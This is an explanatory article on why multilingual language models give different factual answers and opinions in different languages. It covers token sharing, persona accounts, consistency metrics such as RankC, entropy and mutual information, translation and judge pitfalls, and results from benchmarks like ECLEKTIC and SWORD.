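# Cross-lingual inconsistency of facts and values in language models

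## What does it mean for a model to answer differently in different languages?

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that reads and writes text in many languages. Cross-lingual inconsistency is its tendency to give answers that differ in meaning when asked the same question in different languages. It affects answers about plain facts (such as dates and names), disputed political claims, and moral and cultural opinions.

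Wikipedia's only article on Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation founded in 1992, is in Hindi. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when the organisation was founded. The model answered correctly in Hindi but often gave a wrong year in Hebrew. Hindi is the source language in this example, the language in which the fact appeared in the training text. Hebrew is a target language, another language in which someone asks for the fact. The cross-lingual gap is the drop in accuracy from the source language to the target language.

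The opinions a model expresses can also change with the language. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on a statement from the European Values Study, a large opinion survey. The statement was that looking after a seriously ill or frail parent is mainly the adult child's duty. Using the survey's human translations, they found that the model's most frequent answer was agreement in three languages and disagreement in the other five. They tried 720 versions of the prompt in each language, reordering and relabelling the answer options, so the split does not come from a single prompt layout. However, the answers also varied considerably within each language.

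### Facts, disputed claims and values

Kreeda Bharti has only one founding year, so if a model gives 1992 in Hindi and 1986 in Hebrew, at least one answer is wrong. The question of what people owe a frail parent has no agreed correct answer. A survey includes it because Europeans disagree about it, and a model whose answer changes with the language might be reproducing a real difference between populations or might just be producing noise.

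Disputed claims fall between settled facts and values. They are statements about the world on which political communities give conflicting accounts, such as which state owns an island or who started a war. Some have a true answer that one side denies. Others depend partly on law or on what a word means. A collection of text that covers both communities will contain both accounts, often in different languages.

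Even with settled facts, agreement and truth can come apart. Consistency is the agreement of a model's answers with each other, and accuracy is their agreement with the truth. Suppose someone asks for the founding year of Kreeda Bharti once in Hindi and once in Hebrew:

| | Hebrew answer is the same | Hebrew answer is different |
|---|---|---|
| **Hindi answer is right** | 1992 and 1992: consistent and accurate | 1992 and 1986: inconsistent, accurate only in Hindi |
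| **Hindi answer is wrong** | 1986 and 1986: consistent, wrong in both | 1986 and 2001: inconsistent, wrong in both |

A model that wrongly answers 1986 in both languages would get full marks on a test that only compares languages. Such consistent errors do happen. When Piratla and colleagues turned off the randomness in Gemini's choice of words, it answered 1986 every time. For value statements, only the columns of the table apply, because filling in the rows would require first deciding which values are correct.

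### One network, many languages

Training starts with pretraining, which adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that govern its behaviour, so that it can predict how a document continues from its beginning. The documents are books, web pages, code and forum threads, with all the languages mixed together. The result is a base model. Prediction requires much more than grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network needs the procedure for multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28. It learns founding dates the same way, from whatever documents state them.

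The mixture of languages in training data is very uneven. Developers seldom publish the proportions, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated them by letting base models generate text freely, 100,000 passages each, and sorting the output by language. English made up 92% of the output from Llama 3.1, 75% from Google's Gemma 3 and 73% from Qwen 3, a Chinese model whose remaining output was mostly Chinese. In Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, the English share is 43%. Russian is the second most common language in Common Crawl, at about 10%, but made up less than 1.5% of each model's output. The method is indirect, but it did fairly well on Llama 2, whose developers disclosed their proportions. The estimated ranking of languages had a correlation of about 0.8 with the disclosed one.

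The imbalance seems to hurt local knowledge more than general skill. Takase and Honda compared models trained on different amounts of Japanese text. Scores on Japanese translations of mathematics and general-knowledge tests rose with total training computation, whatever the language of the text, while scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the computation spent on Japanese text. The fit was loose in both cases, as one would expect when different companies built the models in different ways.

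Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole common words, fragments of rarer ones or single bytes, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list, the vocabulary. For every number the model learns an embedding, a list of values from which it starts processing that token. All the languages share one vocabulary, so tokens added for one language leave less room for the others. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained otherwise matching models with 54 tokenizers and measured how well each model predicted text in 31 languages. The choice of tokenizer mattered most for the languages with the least training text. In these experiments, giving those languages a larger share of the tokenizer's own training data made prediction in them worse.

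Some tokens serve more than one language. English and Spanish share "actor" and "Batman", which mean the same in both, and "pie", which means "foot" in Spanish. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) tested how much this overlap helps a model apply in one language what it learned in another. They pretrained small models on English plus one other language, then trained them in English only to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested the models on the same task in the other language. With the ordinary overlap, the English–Spanish model got 75% right in Spanish. A model trained on the same text but with no shared tokens got 43%, where guessing would give 33%. In Arabic the figures were 61% and 33%. Sharing only the tokens least alike in meaning was still better than sharing none, and raised the Arabic score to 49%.

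Separate tokens seem to be a more serious barrier for facts than for the skill tested in that experiment. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) made a second "language" by copying English and giving every token a new number, so the two versions differed only in their numbering. They planted invented facts in the training text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and controlled how often each appeared in either version. They then measured how much training on a fact in one version helped with questions in the other, on a scale where 100% means as much as training on it in the same version. The result was about zero at both 360 million and 7 billion parameters, but rose to 83% when they forced matching tokens to share half of each embedding. Real languages are never this cleanly separated, because they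 share some names, numerals and borrowed words, but an ordinary English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters still scored only 0.9%.

A base model continues whatever text it is given, including a question. Post-training turns it into an assistant: developers set up dialogues between a user and an assistant, then adjust the model's parameters so that the assistant's turns come closer to the replies they prefer. When the aim is values and safety, this is also called alignment training. Because the model has already learned facts and opinions from text in many languages before post-training begins, a difference between languages in the finished assistant may come from either pretraining or post-training.

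### Polyglots, multitudes and speakers

Labat and colleagues describe two competing hypotheses about what such training produces. On the polyglot hypothesis, a model has one set of answers and expresses it in every language, much as a person fluent in French and Czech has one opinion about taxes. On the multitude hypothesis, the answer depends on the language of the question, as if many monolingual models with different values shared one network. Neither hypothesis fits all of their survey results. In all eight languages, the seven models they examined closely all rejected the idea that men have more right to scarce jobs than women, but responses to other statements varied by language. A model that answered at random would also give different answers in different languages, so inconsistency between languages is only weak evidence for the multitude hypothesis unless the answers are also reasonably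 consistent within each language.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses a toy example to show how learning to predict text can lead a single network to contain several sets of opinions. In the example, three kinds of author, in equal numbers, write an encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small network to predict them.

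The network's own articles contradicted one another, as the encyclopedia's did, but many were coherent individually. Of all the articles, 31% fitted an A-type author and 33% a B-type author, while the rest made sense only as the work of an O-type. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy, although the training text never named the types. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. The network has learned several speakers, meaning kinds of author whose knowledge, opinions and style it can reproduce, and the text so far determines which one it continues, so it makes little sense to ask what the network as a whole believes.

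The same thing in symbols, with *s* standing for a speaker:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{text}) \, P(\text{answer} \mid \text{text}, s)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of X-type writers and 30% of Y-type writers agree that people have a duty to care for frail parents. If the prompt's language makes an X-type writer 90% likely, the model agrees with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. In a language that makes an X-type writer only 10% likely, that probability falls to 0.35. The model's most likely answer changes from agreement to disagreement, even though the network and the statement are the same.

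The pseudonymous writer janus developed a similar view at length in the forum essay *Simulators* (2022). It separates the simulator, the trained rule that continues any text, from the simulacra, the characters who appear in that text. The prompt determines which characters appear, and the rule does not favor their beliefs, just as the laws of physics do not favor the objects they govern. The essay also points out that pretraining rewards realistic text whether or not it is true, so a good predictor will reproduce people's common mistakes. If a misconception were common among the writers of only one language, one would expect the model to repeat it in that language and perhaps in no other.

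Marks and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, apply the idea to finished assistants. They propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They call these characters personas, though the word more often means an identity stated in the prompt. They credit Andreas and janus, among others, and say they are unsure how completely this account describes assistants. Taken at face value, it favours the polyglot hypothesis, since a single character should have the same opinions in Hindi as in English. For the model to be a multitude instead, either the Assistant's own traits would have to vary with the language or other characters would have to influence the answers.

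It is unclear whether models use the prompt language as a cue to who the speaker is. It is a plausible cue because it is visible from the first word and correlates with country, religion and schooling. But it is imprecise, since people in some twenty countries write Spanish as a national language, and people who write in English disagree about almost everything. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a forum post on recent models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, found that prompts in Arabic generally lowered the scores the models gave to abortion and homosexuality. The post explicitly does not present this as proof that models have a coherent value system for each language.

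Different speakers are one of four explanations for cross-lingual inconsistency, and the other three fit the Kreeda Bharti case at least as well.

- Knowledge may not transfer: the network stored the fact from Hindi text in a form that a Hebrew question does not reach.
- Answers may be unsteady: the fact is available in Hebrew too, but the replies scatter more widely around 1992, so any single one is likelier to miss.
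- The switch into the output language may fail: the early layers of the network, its first steps of computation, arrive at the right answer and the later layers lose it while putting it into Hebrew.
- The prompt language may bring out a different speaker, with other opinions and perhaps other supposed facts.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model, but they lead to different expectations. If the answers vary at random, asking many times and taking the most common answer should help, but that won't work if the model can't retrieve the fact when asked in that language. If the language determines what kind of speaker the model imitates, the answers should lean towards what people who write in that language think, which random variation and missing knowledge give no reason to expect.

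## How is disagreement between languages measured?

Testing these explanations requires measures that keep agreement apart from truth, and the effect of the language apart from random variation. The simplest measure does neither. In 2020 Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues counted the questions a model got right in both of two languages and divided by the number it got right in at least one:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{questions right in both languages}}{\text{questions right in at least one language}}$$

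Suppose a model answers 100 questions in English and in Hungarian. It gives the same right answer to 10 of them and the same wrong answer to 80, and it gets the last 10 right only in English. Its answers agree on 90 questions, but the overlap in correct answers is 10/20, or 50%, because this measure excludes shared mistakes. Low accuracy in one language also limits the score. A model that is right 60 times in English and 20 times in Hungarian cannot score above 20/60, however many of its wrong answers match.

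### Comparing rankings

*Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) introduces RankC, a measure designed to separate consistency from accuracy. Each question is a sentence with a blank, such as "Steve Jobs worked for __", with about ten candidate answers, such as Apple, Nintendo and Berlin. The model gives each candidate a probability, and RankC compares how the candidates rank by probability in two languages, whether or not the top candidate is right.

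For a question with *N* candidates, let P@j be the share of the top *j* candidates that the two lists have in common. The score for the question is a weighted sum of these shares:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \, P@j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{N-k}}$$

Each weight is about 2.7 times the next, so the top of the list matters most. RankC is the average score over all questions.

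If the model ranks three candidates A, B, C in one language and B, A, C in the other, the top candidates differ, so P@1 is 0. The top two are the same pair in a different order, so P@2 is 1, and P@3 is also 1. The weights are proportional to e², e and 1, or about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The score is 0.665 × 0 + 0.245 × 1 + 0.090 × 1, or about 0.335.

If the rankings are A, B, C and A, C, B, the score rises to 0.88. Qi and colleagues illustrate this case with an imagined model that is asked for the original language of *The Godfather*. The model ranks Italian first when asked in English and in Spanish, and it scores 0.88 even though that answer is wrong.

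A RankC score differs from the percentage of answers that match. With ten candidates, the first weight is about 0.63, and a shared top answer also counts towards every later term, so two languages with the same top answer to every question score at least about 79%. Two languages that never share a top answer can still score up to 37%, and random orderings would average about 16%. Qi and colleagues also tried two sets of weights that fall less steeply, but chose the steeper set because it made the most consistent pairs of languages stand out best on a chart.

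When applied to the same models, RankC and the older overlap measure mostly identified the same pairs of languages as highly consistent. RankC added seven pairs that the overlap measure had underrated because accuracy was low in one of the languages, and left out three that the overlap measure had included.

### Comparing repeated answers

RankC needs a fixed list of candidates and access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. The alternative is to ask an open question many times and count the answers. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, asked each question ten times per language at each of two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). Each attempt used one of five phrasings, picked at random.

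Manev compared the resulting distributions using the Jensen–Shannon distance. If answer *i* has share *p*ᵢ in one language and *q*ᵢ in the other, and *m*ᵢ is the average of the two, the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}}$$

The Jensen-Shannon distance is 0 when the answer distributions in two languages are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The chess player Boris Spassky, for example, was a citizen of the Soviet Union and later also of France. Suppose a model is asked for his citizenship ten times in each language, and it names Russia eight times and France twice in English, and the reverse in Spanish. Each country's average share across the two languages is 0.5, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.278, and its square root, the distance, is 0.53. Manev deliberately included facts with several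 acceptable answers, so a large distance does not imply that the answers in either language are wrong.

With so few answers, chance alone produces some distance. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers in both languages, its answers could easily split 6–4 in one and 4–6 in the other, a distance of 0.17. Manev takes the similar pattern at both temperatures as a sign that the differences are not sampling noise. Computing the distance between two batches of answers in the same language would be a more direct check.

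### Does the language predict the answer?

For survey questions, Labat and colleagues count the answers to all 5,760 versions of a question across the eight languages. Plurality agreement is the share of the most common answer. It ignores how the other answers are spread, so a model that splits 50–50 between two options gets the same score as one that splits 50–25–25 among three. Entropy uses the whole distribution. If *R* is the model's response and *p*ᵢ the share of answer *i*, then

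$$H(R) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when the answer never changes, 1 for a 50–50 split and 1.5 for a 50–25–25 split. With five options, the maximum is 2.32. Since moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" is hardly a change of opinion, Labat and colleagues also calculate entropy after merging the options into agree, neutral and disagree, which lowers the maximum to 1.58.

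Neither figure shows whether the language is responsible for the variation. Suppose one model always agrees with a statement in French and always disagrees in Czech, while another splits evenly in both languages. Asked equally often in each language, both have a plurality agreement of 50% and an entropy of 1 bit, but only the first behaves as the multitude hypothesis predicts. Mutual information tells them apart. It is the amount by which knowing the language *L* reduces uncertainty about the response:

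$$I(R;L) = H(R) - \sum_{\ell} P(\ell)\, H(R \mid L=\ell)$$

For the first model, knowing the language removes all uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. For the second, knowing the language doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0.

| Model's behaviour | Agrees in French | Agrees in Czech | Plurality agreement | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
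|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer always | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite answers | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Even split in both | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Different leanings | 75% | 35% | 55% | 0.99 | 0.12 |

Mutual information has to be read alongside entropy, because a perfect polyglot and a model that answers at random both score 0. It can also be low when the answer a user is most likely to see changes with the language. In the last row, which uses the invented X-type and Y-type writers above, the most common answer changes, but the language accounts for only 0.12 of the 0.99 bits.

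Labat and colleagues also calculate how much the order of the options reveals about the answer. There are 120 orders but only eight languages, so each order has fewer answers behind it and can look informative by accident. To make the comparison fairer, they normalise the mutual information between the response and any feature *X* of the prompt:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(R;X)}{H(R)+H(X)}$$

This scale can also understate disagreement between languages. A model that always agrees in four languages and always disagrees in the other four scores only 0.5, because the entropy of eight equally frequent languages is 3 bits.

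### Variation within one language

Any comparison between languages needs a baseline: how much the answers vary when the language stays the same. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, had early models complete paraphrases such as "Albert Einstein was born in" and "Albert Einstein is originally from". Their measure is the share of pairs of paraphrases that produce the same answer. For *n* paraphrases with answers *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, it is

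$$\text{consistency} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a_j]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Four paraphrases make six pairs, so if three produce Ulm and one produces Munich, three pairs match and the score is 50%.

The multilingual model mBERT scored 53% for consistency across English paraphrases. When a model's answers differ that often within English, a similar rate of disagreement between English and Greek is not evidence that language has an effect. Punctuation also affected the results, as removing the final full stop raised the Chinese score from 46% to 51%.

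mBERT's consistency score in Japanese was 52%, almost as high as in English, but it was right only 15% of the time in Japanese, against 35% in English. Part of its consistency came from repeating the same common word. Fierro and Søgaard therefore also counted only the pairs whose answers matched and were right, which gave 28% for English and 10% for Japanese. These models are much weaker than current ones, but consistency scores still need a baseline.

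*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of values, gave eleven models the same 224 scenarios in English and Russian, each with two defensible courses of action. It estimated a noise baseline by randomly splitting repeated runs within one language and measuring the apparent shift between the halves. The models nearly always repeated themselves at temperature 0, so this baseline is very low. It also leaves out the effect of rewording, because the test does not vary the wording.

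Running the same scenario many times can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Didenko and colleagues ran each scenario thirty times, producing more than 6,700 responses per model, but these carry about as much information as one response per scenario. They calculate that treating every run as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

### The form of the question

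Models often favour an option because of its label or position. Zheng and colleagues, whose work Didenko and colleagues review, found that an early Llama model chose A in 35% of cases and D in 16%, although the right answers were evenly distributed. If this bias differs between languages, it can look like a difference in knowledge or values. Labat and colleagues reorder and relabel the options in their survey, which guards against this.

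GYROval keeps the order of the answer options fixed. In 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify the option expressing the value being counted, that option came second. A model that favours the second option more in Russian than in English would therefore appear to express different values in the two languages. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot found no substantial effect of order, but they have no record of how many scenarios or which models it covered.

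Multiple-choice results may also not reflect the answers users see. Manev avoids the format for facts because listing the options lets a model recognize the answer instead of recalling it. For values, Didenko and colleagues cite a study, STONIC, in which the median correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to situations was 0.04. Other work they review found fairly similar results in both formats, so it is unsafe to assume either that the format matters or that it does not.

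Leaving out refusals can also distort the comparison between languages. Suppose a model agrees with a statement in 50 of 100 attempts in both English and Arabic, but in Arabic it refuses to answer in 40 of the 50 attempts where it would have disagreed. Without the refusals, agreement is 83% in Arabic (50 of 60) and 50% in English. Counting refusal as a separate answer avoids this distortion. The problem was small in GYROval, where 1.8% of English responses and 2.1% of Russian ones contained no usable choice, and most of these were blank or unreadable.

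### Translation

If a poor translation changes the question, a model that answers both versions sensibly will look inconsistent. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied five English tests that DeepL had machine-translated into 20 European languages. In the French version of one moral question, "Wrong" became "Faux", which means factually false. A Danish translation changed stopping distance to stopping time, and a Slovenian one changed feet to metres without converting the numbers.

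Such translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points, after controlling for whether the model had solved the English original and for flaws in the English wording. The size of the effect is approximate because AI models identified the errors, and even the best of them agreed only moderately with professional translators. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, similarly found that every model had a lower average score with machine translations than with human ones.

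AI translation can also hide differences between languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that choose among fixed options. The models answered the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. In all 23 combinations of test and language, they scored higher on the AI translation than on the human one, although only 12 of the differences were statistically significant.

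On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, models averaged 91.2% in English, 87.1% in the AI translations and 81.2% in the human ones. The measured gap was therefore about 4 points with AI translations and 10 with human ones. Du and colleagues suggest that AI translations stay closer to the English wording, which makes them easier for the models, and conclude that AI-translated tests understate the gap. That is plausible, but some of the extra 6 points could come from mistakes in the human translations.

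The review in *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) concludes that translation produces systematic biases as well as noise, so translation errors do not cancel out over a large number of questions. Human translations that survey organisations have already used in the field are safer for comparing values, but the files still need checking. In the collection that Labat and colleagues used, some questions were paired with the wrong sentence in another language or with nothing. After repairing the pairings, they kept 142 of 172 questions.

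### Judging long answers

Open-ended answers seldom match word for word, so researchers often ask another language model to judge whether they mean the same thing. Manev used GPT-5.1 to reduce each answer to a standard English form, and acknowledges that it may have got some ambiguous ones wrong. Judges can also add inconsistency of their own. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models as judges in 25 languages. Agreement between a judge's verdicts in different languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was especially poor in low-resource languages, which have little training text.

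Neither larger size nor multilingual training reliably solved the problem in that study. Researchers do not always check for it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 33 papers that used AI judges for several languages or low-resource ones, and found that most relied on a single judge and that authors tended to trust its verdicts too much.

One way round the judge's weakness in other languages is to let it work only in English. In *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call this "translate then evaluate". They put a question to a model in English and in another language, translate the second answer into English, and have an English-language evaluator compare the two. With *r*ₑₙ(*x*) for the English answer to question *x*, *r̂*ₗ(*x*) for the translated answer from language *ℓ*, and *E* for the evaluator's score, the consistency of that language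 over a set *X* of questions is

$$C(\ell) \approx \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} E\big(r_{en}(x), \hat{r}_\ell(x)\big)$$

For factual answers, the evaluator splits each answer into claims and checks how many the other answer supports. It checks in both directions because a short, vague answer may not contradict the English one but still omit most of it. Suppose the English answer makes ten claims and the Hindi answer makes four. If the English answer supports three of the Hindi claims and the Hindi answer supports three of the English claims, the shares are 0.75 and 0.30. Their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower figure, is 0.43.

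The method's accuracy depends on the quality of the translation. To test this, Gupta and colleagues translated English answers into ten languages and back, then compared them with the originals. Scores ranged from 0.86 for Japanese and Tamil to 0.94 for Russian and Spanish, although the underlying answers were the same. The test translates each answer twice, while the method translates it only once, so the test probably overstates the loss. Native speakers who compared answers with their English translations rated how well the information was preserved at 4.26 out of 5 on average. The translator may also clean up garbled answers, which would make the model look more consistent than it is.

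When the English answer is the reference, a correct Hindi answer loses points for disagreeing with an incorrect English one. A Hindi score of 0.6 is also hard to interpret without knowing how a second English answer would score against the first, since a model rarely writes the same long answer twice.

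## How often do factual answers change with the language?

The first broad measurements come from models much weaker than current ones. Qi and colleagues took two existing collections of fill-in-the-blank questions and kept only the questions available in every language, leaving one set of 6,792 questions in 17 languages and another of 3,070 questions in 53. The least consistent model they compared was BLOOM-3b, an open model from 2022 with 3 billion parameters, which had an average RankC score of 25% across all pairs of the 17 languages.

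Random rankings would average about 16%, so BLOOM's rankings in two typical languages had little in common. Scores also varied widely between language pairs. The score for English was 52% with Spanish and 49% with Vietnamese, but 26% with Hungarian and 24% with Greek.

In all three models that Qi and colleagues compared closely, answers in Vietnamese and Turkish agreed well with answers in English, French, Spanish and Catalan. Vietnamese and Turkish are unrelated to these European languages but also use the Latin alphabet. Answers in Russian and Ukrainian, which are closely related and both use the Cyrillic alphabet, also agreed well with each other. Answers in Dutch agreed with those in the four European languages in two of the models but not in BLOOM, whose training text contained no Dutch.

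The best predictor of consistency between two languages was the share of tokens they had in common. Across the 53 languages, this share correlated with consistency at 0.61 to 0.65, depending on the model. The correlation was 0.28 to 0.40 for belonging to the same language family, and at most 0.23 for similar grammar or geographical closeness. Even closely related languages could produce different answers when the words of a particular question differed. BLOOM-3b answered that David Cameron worked in London when asked in Russian, but in Moscow when asked in Ukrainian. The two languages share most of their tokens overall, but the two versions of this question shared only 17%.

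Qi and colleagues also tested whether editing a fact in English would change it in other languages. They altered a small part of BLOOM-3b's network to replace the stored fact that Steve Jobs worked for Apple with the claim that he worked for Microsoft. Apple's share of the two companies' combined score fell from 0.95 to 0.19 in English, from 0.93 to 0.12 in Spanish and from 0.99 to 0.24 in Vietnamese. It fell only to 0.81 in Hungarian and 0.91 in Greek, so Apple still scored higher than Microsoft in both. The names had the same tokens in all five languages, so differences in spelling can't explain the result.

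Five other edits followed the same pattern, though an edit in one language could still partly affect another. After an edit that credited Samsung with an Intel chip, Intel's share in Greek dropped from 0.93 to 0.55. Six facts in one small model are limited evidence, but they suggest that the consistency score reflects some knowledge shared between languages, as well as facts the model learned separately in each.

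### Facts found mainly in one language

A model that correctly names the capital of China in 17 languages may have learned the fact separately in each one. In *ECLEKTIC*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowledge passes from one language to another by using facts that probably appeared in only one language in a model's training data. They sampled articles from the July 2023 versions of Wikipedia in 12 languages, choosing those with no counterpart in the other 11. Gemini then wrote a question and answer from the opening sentences of each article.

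Human annotators removed questions about general knowledge and added details that a foreign reader would need. For instance, they changed a question about the television series *Survivor* to specify the Israeli version. Other annotators checked the translations. The final test has 384 questions in all 12 languages, including the earlier one about the founding of an Indian sports organisation.

Goldman and colleagues report two scores, both of which require a correct answer in the source language as well as the target language:

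$$\text{overall success} = \frac{\text{right in both}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{transfer score} = \frac{\text{right in both}}{\text{right in the source language}}$$

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 German questions correctly in German, and 40 of those 60 correctly in Korean as well. Its overall success is 40% (40 of 100) and its transfer score is 67% (40 of 60). The best models in early 2025 had similar scores. Gemini 2.0 Pro had an overall success of about 42% and a transfer score of 65%, and GPT-4o had 39% and 67%. Four small open models did far worse, with overall success between 2% and 9% and transfer scores between 17% and 40%.

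When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant Wikipedia passage in its original language, overall success rose from 35% to 94%. The model could answer a Hebrew question from a Hindi passage but often could not recall the fact without the passage, so misunderstood questions were not the main problem.

The test assumes that a fact missing from a language's Wikipedia is also rare in the rest of that language's training text. This is hard to check, but the results do not depend on obscure articles. Goldman and colleagues built a second test from the most-read articles missing from at least one of the 12 Wikipedias, on which Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 68%.

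A low transfer score can also come from unsteady answers. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly in any language, half of its correct Hindi answers will meet an incorrect answer in Hebrew, although it does equally well in both. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, therefore asked 20 models each question ten times per language. If *s*ᵢ is the share of correct answers to question *i* in the source language and *t*ᵢ the average share in the target languages, then

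$$\text{transfer score} = \frac{\sum_i s_i t_i}{\sum_i s_i}, \qquad \text{HAT score} = \frac{\sum_i s_i t_i}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The second measure, the hardness-adjusted transfer (HAT) score, is the slope of the line through zero that best predicts *t* from *s*. In the example, both shares are 0.5 for every question, so the transfer score is 50% but the HAT score is 100%. A HAT score of 80% means the model is right in other languages about four-fifths as often as in the source language.

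These are some of the ECLEKTIC results that Bajpai and colleagues obtained:

| Model | Right in source language | Right in other languages | Transfer score | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5% | 60.5% | 78% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5% | 45.2% | 67% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8% | 44.1% | 70% | 75% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28.1% | 22.6% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8% | 25.4% | 61% | 82% |

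For most of these models, a lack of knowledge causes more errors than the change of language. Gemini 3 Flash was wrong 31.5% of the time in the source language and 39.5% of the time in other languages, a cross-lingual gap of 8 points. Models with similar knowledge can still differ in how well that knowledge transfers between languages. Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B were about equally accurate in the source language, but GPT-OSS lost less than half as much accuracy as Gemma in other languages.

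The new transfer scores are only roughly comparable with those from 2025, because the two studies used different AI judges and collected different numbers of answers. The newer models' training data may also include articles written since then in the other languages, or the test itself. Either would make transfer look better than it is.

### Facts about countries

Easier questions produce a gap too. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) asked 14 open models which country various cities, artists, politicians and landmarks belong to. They used about 800 questions in each of 13 languages and paired each language with one country, such as Arabic with Saudi Arabia and Swahili with Kenya. They compared the error rate for a country's facts in its own language with the rate in the other twelve.

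All 14 models made more errors in other languages than in the country's own language. The error rate rose from 2% to 10% for Llama-3-70B, the most accurate model, and from 10% to 46% for the small Gemma-2-2B. Several models correctly placed the artist Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English, Hindi or Swahili.

The design probably exaggerates the gap, because when the question is in the country's own language, the right answer is always that country. A model that answered "Saudi Arabia" to every Arabic question would get all the Saudi questions right in Arabic, even if it had learned no facts about them. Some errors also come from the spelling of names. When asked in Hindi where Dijon is, Llama-3-70B confused the name with part of "Rio de Janeiro" and answered Brazil.

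*MultiLoKo* avoids the problem of the predictable answer by using a wider range of local questions. Its developers collected 500 questions separately for each of 31 languages, and the dataset includes human translations into and out of English. The language of a question substantially affected whether the 11 models tested could answer it. Replacing local questions with ones translated from English could also change the best models' scores by more than 20 points, and it greatly changed which languages appeared difficult. A test made up only of translated English questions can therefore misrepresent what a model knows in Thai or Swahili.

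### Recognising false statements

All these tests measure whether a model produces or chooses a correct answer. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also reject incorrect ones. They sampled 500 true statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and made four false versions of each by replacing the subject or the object. Some replacements were random, and others were items with the same kind of relation elsewhere in the database. "Paris is the capital of France" might become "Paris is the capital of the violin" or "Paris is the capital of Peru". Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all 2,500 statements as sentences in eight languages, and five models judged whether each was true.

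Llama 3.1 8B accepted true statements most often in the Asian languages, but in Korean it also called most of the false ones true. It accepted 88% of the true statements in Korean, 85% in German and 80% in English. It rejected only 27% of the false statements in Korean, compared with 53% in German and 72% in English.

Qwen3-14B had the opposite bias. It rejected more false statements in Korean than in English, but it also rejected or failed to judge most of the true ones, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show better judgment. The table shows both rates, with the four kinds of false statement averaged together. A model whose answers didn't depend on the statement would score about 50% in the last column, whichever answer it gave more often.

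| Model | Language | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 80% | 72% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Korean | 88% | 27% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | English | 58% | 68% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | Korean | 22% | 77% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | English | 75% | 84% | 79% |
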